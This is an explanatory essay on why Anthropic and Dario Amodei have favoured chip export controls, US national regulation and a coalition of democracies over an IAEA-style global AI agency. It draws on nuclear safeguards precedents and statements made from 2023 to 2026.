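# Anthropic's Preference for Export Controls and National Rules over a Global AI Body

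## The idea of a global AI agency and its alternatives

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models that competes with ChatGPT. Individuals pay for subscriptions, while businesses and software developers pay to build the models into their own products. In November 2026 the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

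Since 2023 Anthropic has argued for limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, for democratic countries to lead in AI, and for binding safety rules in the United States. A worldwide agency to regulate AI has played a much smaller part in its proposals. Countries can cooperate without such an agency by sharing test results, warning each other of accidents or even agreeing on limits, and by 2026 Amodei was calling for coordination with China.

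### What an agency would do

An international agency, in this debate, means a standing body that states create to set rules for AI, to inspect, or to enforce. Proposals differ a good deal in how much they would hand over to it. Six jobs come up again and again, and a body could do some of them without the others:

- Setting standards. The agency would decide, for example, which tests a developer must run before it releases a frontier model (a model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time), and which results should stop the release.
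- Inspecting. Its staff would visit developers and data centres to check that they match what governments have declared.
- Verifying limits. If states agreed to cap the size of training runs, someone would have to confirm that nobody was going over the cap. This is harder than checking safety paperwork, because a cheat has every reason to hide.
- Enforcing, either through its own penalties or by referring an offender to a body that can punish.
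- Handling incidents. An AI agent that breaks into computer systems can do damage in several countries before any one government understands what has happened.
- Sharing benefits, such as access to models, computing power or expertise, with states that accept the restrictions.

A global agency could set standards and collect incident reports with little more than a secretariat and willing members. Most of the disagreement is about inspection and enforcement, which require governments to let outsiders into companies and sites they regard as strategic.

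### The nuclear model

People who want a strong agency usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. It helps countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming, and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty connects these two jobs. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks, and in return they keep their access to civilian nuclear technology.

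The checks start with a safeguards agreement between the state and the IAEA. For a treaty member without nuclear weapons, the agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory. The state declares what it holds and where, and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample the material, and they leave seals and cameras behind. They judge how much missing material would matter by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, a type of agreement introduced in 1997, which gives inspectors access to places where the state has declared no nuclear material.

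Inspectors who find a breach report it to the IAEA's Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board can demand a remedy, and it reports the breach to the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off its help and suspend the member. The Council decides on sanctions and force, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto there.

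North Korea's case went through the whole procedure. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that their samples did not match the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused them access to two more sites, and in 1993 the IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council, which called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The inspectors had detected the problem, but enforcement mostly failed or came too late.

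The analogy has a more basic problem for AI, because IAEA inspection falls mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty, which are also the five countries with vetoes, have voluntary safeguards agreements that cover only part of what they own. An agency for frontier AI would have to begin with the countries that do have the technology, above all the United States and China, and either could veto a penalty against itself. The analogy still has some value, since the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the two rivals did this without a global agency.

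Leaders of two of Anthropic's main competitors have nevertheless endorsed models of this kind. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and two colleagues called for something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested pairing an IAEA-like monitor with an international research centre.

### Why chips are the point of control

A trained AI model is harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because the model is a file that anyone holding it can copy. Most ideas for monitoring AI therefore start from compute, the processing power developers use to train and run models, and from the specialised chips that provide it.

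Developers measure training compute in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. SB 53, a 2025 California law on large AI developers, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 10^11 chip-seconds at full speed. That is 58 days on 20,000 chips, or nearly five months at 40% of full speed, which is closer to what large runs achieve. The chips alone would draw about 14 megawatts. Such a site needs a large building, a heavy power connection and a very large hardware order, none of which is easy to conceal.

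The chip supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest patterns. A government with influence over these companies can affect who gets advanced chips anywhere in the world.

Export controls are government limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department keeps the list, and a seller needs a licence to ship a listed chip to a restricted country. The rules also cover some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which lets Washington restrict exports from a factory in Taiwan. Since October 2022, the United States has applied broad controls to AI chips and chip-making machines bound for China.

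An inspectorate and an export control both depend on chips being scarce and traceable. Inspectors would count the chips of countries that had agreed to inspection, to check that they were keeping their promises. An export control keeps chips away from countries that have made no such promises, but it doesn't track what permitted buyers do with theirs. Both weaken over time as developers find ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a threshold of 10^26 operations lets through stronger models each year.

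### Federal and state law in the United States

National rules are the other main alternative to a global agency. In the United States, both the federal government and the states can make them. States can pass laws on safety, consumer protection and business conduct unless federal law displaces them, which is called pre-emption. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid act of Congress overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can pre-empt state law openly, by writing into an act that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer pre-emption when a state law contradicts a federal one or when federal rules cover the whole subject.

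Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and states such as California have passed their own AI laws. An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not by itself cancel state law. The White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists an order of 11 December 2025 on a "national policy framework" for AI, in which Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

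The United States would have to go through the same system to join an international agency. Joining by treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress would probably also have to pass a law before inspectors could enter a private data centre.

### What exists in late 2026

No body today does for AI what the IAEA does for nuclear material. The United Nations has two newer and much weaker institutions. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. Its 40 members serve until February 2029 and write a yearly assessment of the evidence on AI's benefits and risks. The panel is not a regulator and will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* by UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western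 Europe. The consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the members, as New Kerala reported in *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts*.

The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all governments that came out of the same resolution. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia (United Nations, 2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts it at more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The co-chairs produced a non-binding summary of the main themes, including the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI.

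China has gone further and founded an organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will be based. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Eight more states joined soon afterwards, but in August WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*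 (2026). Judging by its name and announced principles, WAICO will probably not carry out inspections, though it is too early to tell.

The clearest official request for something like an IAEA came in September 2026, when leaders and ministers of 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, but they did not mention punishment. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Japan. Kazakhstan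 signed on to both this call and WAICO, so some governments evidently do not see the two as rival camps.

### The position of the US government

The United States, whose consent would matter most, opposes all of these proposals. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed international bodies writing governance frameworks for AI, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Daily Tribune, 2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents that rejection as a way for other countries to gain "real AI sovereignty" by adopting American technology. On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his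 country opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

In the same speech he said that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management, and his officials are open to some kinds of cooperation. In June a State Department official saw value in working with other countries on concrete harms, and by November the administration had opened a dialogue with China on AI. China's stated position is more open to a global body. The Irish Times reported in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) that China does not object to international oversight within a UN framework. China risks little by taking this position as long as Washington's refusal keeps it from being tested.

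Since July 2025 at the latest, an American company that campaigned for a global agency would have been opposing its own government's declared policy, with little chance of success. That policy cannot explain Anthropic's choices in 2023 and 2024, when President Joe Biden's administration was signing international statements on AI safety, including one alongside China at Britain's summit in November 2023.

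### Arrangements short of an agency

Companies and governments have produced several alternatives. Hassabis has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under federal supervision. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The same month, OpenAI called for an American-led global AI safety coalition, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*.

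Reporters have sometimes treated such plans and a global agency as the same thing, although an American-led coalition, an industry regulator and a UN inspectorate would answer to different people. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* says Anthropic wants an international watchdog, and Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, describes the September call as echoing a body that Anthropic had proposed. Whether Anthropic went that far has to be judged from its own statements.

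The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 is a good example of cooperation without a global agency. France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it together with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Oversight stays with "competent national authorities", and independent third parties carry out the evaluations. Neither the US nor the Chinese government signed.

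Washington prefers voluntary commitments at home. In September 2026 Trump signed a safety accord with large technology companies, and IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) reports the criticism that the government increasingly depends on private firms to assess and control their own systems. An international agency would at least put the assessor outside both the company and the country that profits from it. A national regulator with real powers could be outside the company, but not the country.

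## What Anthropic has said about an international agency

Between July 2023 and June 2026, Anthropic's leaders made a series of long public statements about how governments should handle AI. They did not call for an international agency in any of the main ones or argue against one by name. They expressed doubt about international cooperation in general, most bluntly in January 2026, though Amodei made exceptions for a few dangers.

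### The Security Council and the Senate, July 2023

Anthropic had an early chance to support an international agency on 18 July 2023, when co-founder Jack Clark was one of two outside experts to address the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres spoke first, according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). He welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body on AI and named three models for it: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. The new body would gather expertise for governments that lacked it and run whatever monitoring the members agreed on.

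Clark spoke next and did not address the proposal. He told the Council that governments could not leave AI to companies, and that they must "come together" and make the development of powerful systems a shared endeavour. His practical request was narrower. He wanted governments to invest in ways of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and flaws, because there were no agreed standards for such tests and companies therefore knew much more than the officials dealing with them. He listed the European Union's planned law, China's rules on generative AI, an American risk framework and Britain's coming summit as encouraging signs. A UN body that pooled expertise would have reduced the officials' lack of knowledge, so he could have endorsed one without changing his argument.

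Clark warned in the speech that any failed approach to regulation would start with "grand policy ideas that are not supported by effective measurements". This was probably not a reply to Guterres, though it could be read as one. Clark (2023) published his script in *AI Safety and Corporate Power* and estimated that it differed from the speech by about 20 words, so he had most likely written the warning before he heard Guterres. The warning also applies as much to a national regulator as to a global one.

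In the same post, Clark said he worried about both the safety of the technology and the political power it was giving to private companies. He thought solving the first problem without the second might not mean much, because society would become so unstable. This is a strong argument for public control of AI companies, but it doesn't settle whether national governments or an international body should exercise that control. Russia made the plainest objection to an agency that day, when its delegate told the Security Council that his country opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI".

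A week later Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate and addressed all his requests to the American government. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) asked it to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making machines to the trained models on companies' servers. Amodei also wanted new models to pass safety tests during training and before release, and he wanted public money to support the science of testing. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency for measurement, oversee the work.

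Amodei argued, as he has ever since, that control of the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead. He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. He also reminded the senators that he had signed a statement that year calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He did not propose a global institution to address that risk. He said such long-term risks were too abstract for policy to tackle directly, so governments should practise on nearer ones.

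The other two witnesses went further, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported an international coordinating body as well as a national agency. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal researcher who helped invent modern AI methods, wanted UN-level safety rules, an agreement with China on those rules, and research labs under multilateral oversight.

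The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, then asked the panel whether there were rogue nations that the United States needed to bring into "some international body of cooperation". Russell and Bengio answered. Amodei didn't, but nobody had asked him specifically, and Blumenthal next asked him about emergency brakes for AI systems. Near the end, Amodei said he was "very agnostic" about whether a new American agency or an existing one should handle testing. He cared more about speed, and wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026 because of the danger from biological weapons. Treaties can take years to negotiate, so someone with that deadline would be unlikely to start with one.

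### Essays and summits, 2024 and 2025

Amodei's October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is mostly about the good that AI could do, but it also proposes an entente, a coalition of democracies that gains a lead in AI and offers its benefits to states that join. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Dwight Eisenhower announced in a 1953 speech to the UN that also proposed the body that became the IAEA. Amodei kept the bargain, in which countries receive a technology's benefits in return for restraint, but the coalition would set the terms itself, and he did not propose an agency to administer them.

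In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series that began in Britain in 2023. In a statement on 11 February, Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. He thought the participants had shown too little urgency, and he wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on its security risks and on the coming economic disruption. He also asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the dangers of models that developers in their countries were building.

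The Paris statement illustrates how someone can reject an international agency without rejecting cooperation. Amodei complained that an international meeting had done too little, which suggests he thinks such meetings can be useful. But he wanted the summits to set an agenda and left enforcement to each government. He proposed neither a treaty nor a permanent body.

Amodei explained his doubts more fully in March 2025 at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Michael Froman, the think tank's president, asked about the dialogue on AI that the Biden administration had started with China. Amodei supported the dialogue but was "not especially optimistic that it would work". He could imagine laws that restrained companies in the United States and allied democracies, but found it hard to imagine two rival powers slowing down much when the technology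 might have more economic and military value than everything else put together.

Amodei made an exception for AI systems that act on their own against human interests, which he thought could threaten all of humanity. He compared this danger to nuclear safety and proliferation, and was "relatively optimistic" that the two countries could agree on something narrow. He thought more collaboration might become possible if strong evidence showed that the danger was imminent, but he still didn't expect to change the competition between them. No one, including Froman's audience, brought up the UN, a treaty or the IAEA, which is best known for its work on nuclear proliferation.

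These answers have a weakness that Amodei partly acknowledged. If governments wait for strong evidence of imminent danger before they cooperate, they will only start building verification when they already need it. The IAEA took years to develop its inspections, and had to tighten them in the 1990s after Iraq hid a weapons programme from it. The evidence could come too late for an agency to help much, even if everyone wanted one by then.

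### The case against a halt, January 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Amodei described himself as "generally a skeptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI", his broadest stated doubt from the period. Most of his reasoning appears in a passage about a narrower idea, that the world could stop or substantially slow AI development, which he called "fundamentally untenable".

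He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that even if democracies restricted all their own companies by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He did not see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop, given the technology's enormous military and economic value and the lack of a "meaningful enforcement mechanism".

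In the essay, Amodei also expected each generation of AI to help design the next, so the leading country might pull away from the others permanently. If he is right, cheating is a greater risk, because a government that broke an agreement for a few months might gain a lead that its rivals could never close. Verification would have to be very good and very quick before any government could safely rely on it.

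Amodei instead proposed denying authoritarian countries chips and chip-making machines, which he called the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. Democracies could then "spend" the extra time, which he had called "breathing room" in his 2023 testimony, on building AI more carefully, while laws and industry standards restrained the race between their own companies. By 2026 he had become less open to slowing down. In 2023 he told the Senate that a substantial slowdown might be a necessary result of strict testing, but in 2026 he hoped for "a slight moderation".

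The enforcement argument is serious, since the North Korean case shows how little inspectors can do when a determined government ignores them. But it applies to a halt, the most demanding agreement that states could make, and an agency could also do more modest work, such as setting testing standards or collecting accident reports. Amodei's general scepticism would seem to cover this work too, but he gives no specific reason in the essay why it would fail. Supporters of an agency could also reply that the missing enforcement mechanism is one of the things they want to build.

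There is also some tension between Amodei's doubts and his confidence in chip controls. If governments can control chips tightly enough to hold China back, they might also be able to offer it access to chips in return for inspections. Amodei did not discuss this trade, but he did write that denial would work for only a few years because China would eventually make its own chips. That would also limit the value of chips in a negotiation.

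The essay contains two exceptions to his scepticism. The first is biological weapons, where he thought there was some chance of global restraint because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". He pointed to existing treaties as a precedent, but the main one, the Biological Weapons Convention, is an awkward example. It took effect in 1975 and has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining, and talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The treaty suggests that rivals can agree on a ban, and also why they might want an agency to check it.

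The second exception is repression. Amodei wanted an international taboo against the worst abuses of AI, and thought that some uses of it for mass surveillance, propaganda and offensive warfare should count as crimes against humanity. He acknowledged that political opinion had turned against international cooperation and norms, but argued that the world sorely needed them in this case. The International Criminal Court can try people for crimes against humanity, but he didn't mention a court or any other body that would apply the rule.

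### Sovereign states and nuclear material, June 2026

By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding regulation in the United States. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the country regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, with compulsory tests and the power to block a release. It also proposed a coalition of democracies to coordinate safety rules and control the chip supply chain, which he hoped the whole world would eventually join. He described the coalition as "coordination among sovereign states, with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs".

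That is as close as Amodei came to ruling out an agency with powers of its own. Full national authority is hard to reconcile with international inspectors who can enter a data centre over a government's objection, or with a body that can block a model's release. But states could still agree to inspections by treaty and keep the right to withdraw, as members of the IAEA do, and most governments would regard that as an exercise of sovereignty. He may only have meant to reassure readers that the coalition would not become a world government.

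Aviation, which Amodei used as an analogy, has an international agency. ICAO, one of the models Guterres named in 2023, is a UN body that sets safety standards and audits how well its member states apply them. National authorities such as the FAA certify aircraft and punish airlines. The FAA also uses ICAO's standards to judge other countries' regulators, and restricts airlines from countries that fall short. Amodei wanted compatible standards across the coalition and regulators who learned from one another, which is much of what ICAO does for aviation, but he did not propose a body to do it.

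Amodei also wrote in the essay that the most powerful systems might soon look less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and so threaten humanity as a whole. He concluded that governments "may need more aggressive regulatory measures", but warned against getting ahead of the evidence. He didn't specify the measures or say whether they would be national or international. Later he compared AI to nuclear weapons again, to argue that it would reshape all geopolitical strategy, and then turned to the coalition. The essay doesn't mention the UN, the IAEA or a treaty.

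### Why an agency is missing

Some of the possible reasons are innocent. A Senate subcommittee writes American law, so a witness there can be expected to talk about American law. Amodei also explained in June 2026 that he was writing mainly about US policy because Anthropic is an American company. These reasons are less convincing for the Security Council, where the Secretary-General had just raised the subject, or for an evening with foreign-policy specialists.

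Washington's hostility explains more of the later record. In January 2026 Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation, and an international agency would have been much harder to win support for. But he also took pride in Anthropic's support for policies "at odds with government policy", so official disapproval alone did not keep the company quiet. Anthropic also had little to fear on this subject in 2023, when Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI called for something like the IAEA.

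Clark reasonably argued in 2023 that inspectors would have little to inspect without reliable tests, and Amodei later wrote that transparency laws, export controls and data collection had "felt like all that was possible". By June 2026, Amodei believed the risks had clearly arrived. He went from calling for disclosure at home to calling for compulsory testing, but he still wanted governments to coordinate internationally without a common regulator.

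A less flattering explanation is that this preference serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, whereas a global agency would inspect Anthropic itself. Its support for compulsory tests on its own models counts against this explanation, although a company may well prefer a regulator it knows in Washington to an unfamiliar one abroad.

Amodei's view of China probably explains more than any of these. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he feared might use AI to seize or entrench power, ahead of democratic governments and AI companies. An agency that included all states would have to let China help write and apply the rules, whereas a coalition of democracies could set its conditions first and let China decide whether to meet them.

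## The entente of democracies

In his 2024 case for an entente, Amodei thought powerful AI would inherently improve health and reduce poverty, but he saw "no strong reason" to believe that it would favour democracy or peace in the same way. If anything, he expected it to improve propaganda and surveillance, two of an autocrat's main tools. He concluded that democracies had to set the terms on which powerful AI arrived, and he called the entente his "current guess" at how to do it.

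### How the strategy works

*Machines of Loving Grace* proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply of chips and chip-making machines, block or delay its adversaries' access to both, and train larger models on more compute as fast as it can. Amodei wanted this to give the coalition a clear advantage, but thought that even a temporary one might be enough.

The coalition then uses its lead to build "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick. It also offers a carrot, a share in the benefits of powerful AI, to any country that supports its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accept, the holdouts become more isolated, until even the worst adversaries would do better to take the same bargain than to keep competing with a stronger opponent.

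Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991". That was the year the Soviet Union broke up, when many people believed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's claim that liberal democracy had won for good. Amodei also thought democratic governments might provide people in autocracies with information and AI services that dictators could not block, and he imagined dissidents carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

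He admitted that this would be very difficult and would take close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, as well as "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance incentives and pressure.

### The RAND paper and Atoms for Peace

In a footnote, Amodei credits the term to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute that has long advised the US government on defence, and describes the paper's strategy as roughly the same as his. RAND does not appear to have published anything under that title. Anthropic and RAND were close at the time. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had been one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission.

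The nearest published equivalent came from Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), whose *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* sketched eight futures for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In one, the United States and the European Union agree on common rules and keep chips and data from their rivals, and the gap between the two sides widens. Pavel and colleagues thought many policymakers were hoping for something like this, but that it would require American researchers to stay ahead, companies and agencies to adopt AGI quickly, and developers to keep AGI under control. Allies would also have to stay united, because the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone. Even then, Pavel and colleagues weren't sure that leading would help, since a country that followed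 closely behind might get the same benefits.

Other RAND publications describe alternatives to Amodei's entente. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argued that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will keep an overwhelming advantage, is a serious danger to the United States. They proposed making the country resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report on a policy exercise, uses "entente" in almost the opposite sense to Amodei's. The participants most worried about safety were prepared to sacrifice absolute advantage over China to reach one.

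"Entente" is French for "understanding". The word is best known from the Triple Entente of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War, a loose set of agreements among states that feared the same rival. Amodei's coalition also has a common opponent and very little formal structure.

Amodei models the bargain on Atoms for Peace, under which the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries in return for promises to use them peacefully. His coalition would supply AI in return for political support. AI suits this kind of deal better in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer, while a reactor remains in the country that received it. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. But the power to cut off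 customers also makes the offer less attractive, since a country that runs its hospitals and ministries on foreign models would depend on its supplier's continued goodwill.

The entente also differs in that it needs the coalition to be the only good supplier, or at least by far the best one. The Soviet Union had its own bomb by 1949 and provided reactors to friendly countries, so other governments could choose between two suppliers. Eisenhower could not use reactors to isolate the Soviet Union, and he brought it into the agency that his speech proposed.

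### The coalition of June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei turned the entente into a coalition with six tasks:

- Members share chips and chip-making machines freely with each other and jointly deny them to adversaries.
- They coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks. Their police and intelligence services also work together against misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a biological weapon.
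- They spread AI's benefits among themselves and to developing countries, for instance by aligning their procedures for approving new medicines.
- They defend each other with AI and against adversaries' AI. This includes sharing intelligence and making sure that the group produces enough drones, cyberdefences and classified compute.
- They reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.
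- They coordinate economic support, because a crisis of employment in one country can spread to others.

By 2026 Amodei's tone was milder than in 2024. He wrote of mutual defence instead of military superiority and dropped "eternal 1991", though he still wanted democracies to "contain and outcompete" regimes that stayed committed to repression. The terms of membership also changed. Under the 2024 proposal, a country would join by supporting a strategy to promote democracy. In 2026 Amodei proposed starting with like-minded democracies and then admitting states that were "less naturally aligned" but prepared to meet the coalition's standards, so in principle a government could qualify by limiting what it does with AI.

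Members need safeguards similar to those that Amodei recommended for the United States in the same essay. Autonomous weapons would be subject to control by courts, legislation and senior officers, and ideally the police could not use them at all. The state could no longer buy personal data in bulk from brokers and analyse it for surveillance. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. Amodei proposed these safeguards to fix gaps in American law. The law still allows the purchases from data brokers, so the United States, which would have to lead the coalition, does not yet meet its conditions.

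Amodei described no secretariat, inspectors, voting rule or process for settling disputes. This matters a great deal for a group whose members receive restricted chips and promise not to use AI to spy on their own people, though it might not matter much for sharing the results of safety tests. Someone has to decide whether an applicant qualifies, and what to do when a member elects a government that starts using AI against its opponents. If the founding documents don't assign these decisions, the United States will probably make them, because its companies and export rules have the most influence over who gets chips.

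CoCom, a Cold War committee based in Paris, is a precedent for a lightly built coalition of this kind. The United States and its allies used it from about 1950 to 1994 to coordinate their limits on sales to the Soviet bloc. It had a small staff and no treaty, and each government enforced the rules on its own companies. It lasted more than 40 years, which counts in Amodei's favour. But in the 1980s Western officials discovered that a subsidiary of Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom could not punish the company, so the Japanese government and the US Congress responded instead. Even CoCom had a permanent office and regular meetings, which is more than Amodei specified.

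The lack of detail may be deliberate, since he was listing principles in a short section of a long essay.

### The argument for a lead

The case for the coalition rests on the claims that AI will determine national power, that a lead of a few years is decisive, that democracies will use AI better than autocracies, and that countries outside the coalition would rather join it than race against it.

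Amodei's argument about power starts from his image of powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In June 2026 he imagined 100 million of them, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research and so on. If he is right, few other national assets would compare. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, disputes that having the technology would necessarily bring dominance. A state with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means, which CNAS thinks could sometimes be unworkable. CNAS shares some of Anthropic's outlook. It wants American technology kept out of China's AI development, and its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, joined Anthropic's trust in 2025.

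Amodei's own 2024 essay gives a reason for caution. He wrote that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit AI's effects, and he thought that AI's help in building better AI would matter less than readers might imagine. By January 2026 his view had changed considerably, and he thought this process might give the leading country a permanent lead.

Amodei wrote that a nation even three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) put American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones and said that tighter controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Even if the controls achieved this, the lead would be shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison. He could reply that a year will count for more as AI speeds up. Anthropic makes a similar argument, that more compute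 allows more experiments, which yield better methods, and that models will increasingly do this research themselves.

Anthropic's account of how China has kept up weakens this reply. Anthropic says that Chinese companies train on smuggled or rented American chips and copy the abilities of American models by harvesting their answers, known as distillation, and so get near the frontier "at a fraction of the cost". If so, a close follower can gain much of what the leader paid for, as Pavel and colleagues suspected. Anthropic wants governments to close both routes, and whether they can depends largely on export controls.

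The claim that democracies will use AI better has two parts, one about repression and one about war. Anthropic argues that dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and arrest others, and that AI could remove this limit. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. On war, Amodei fears that an autocracy with better AI could overpower the democracies.

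*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, objects that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own citizens and doesn't show that the government threatens other countries. It argues that a better test for trusting a country with new weapons is whether it is aggressive. The article adds that Anthropic was supplying the US military under a president who had just invaded another country.

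This is a good objection to dividing the world into democracies and autocracies, but it is weaker against the coalition of June 2026. A government that represses its own people with AI does serious harm even if it never acts abroad, and Amodei's conditions would apply to democracies too. He also wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. However, nobody in his design could hold the strongest member to the conditions.

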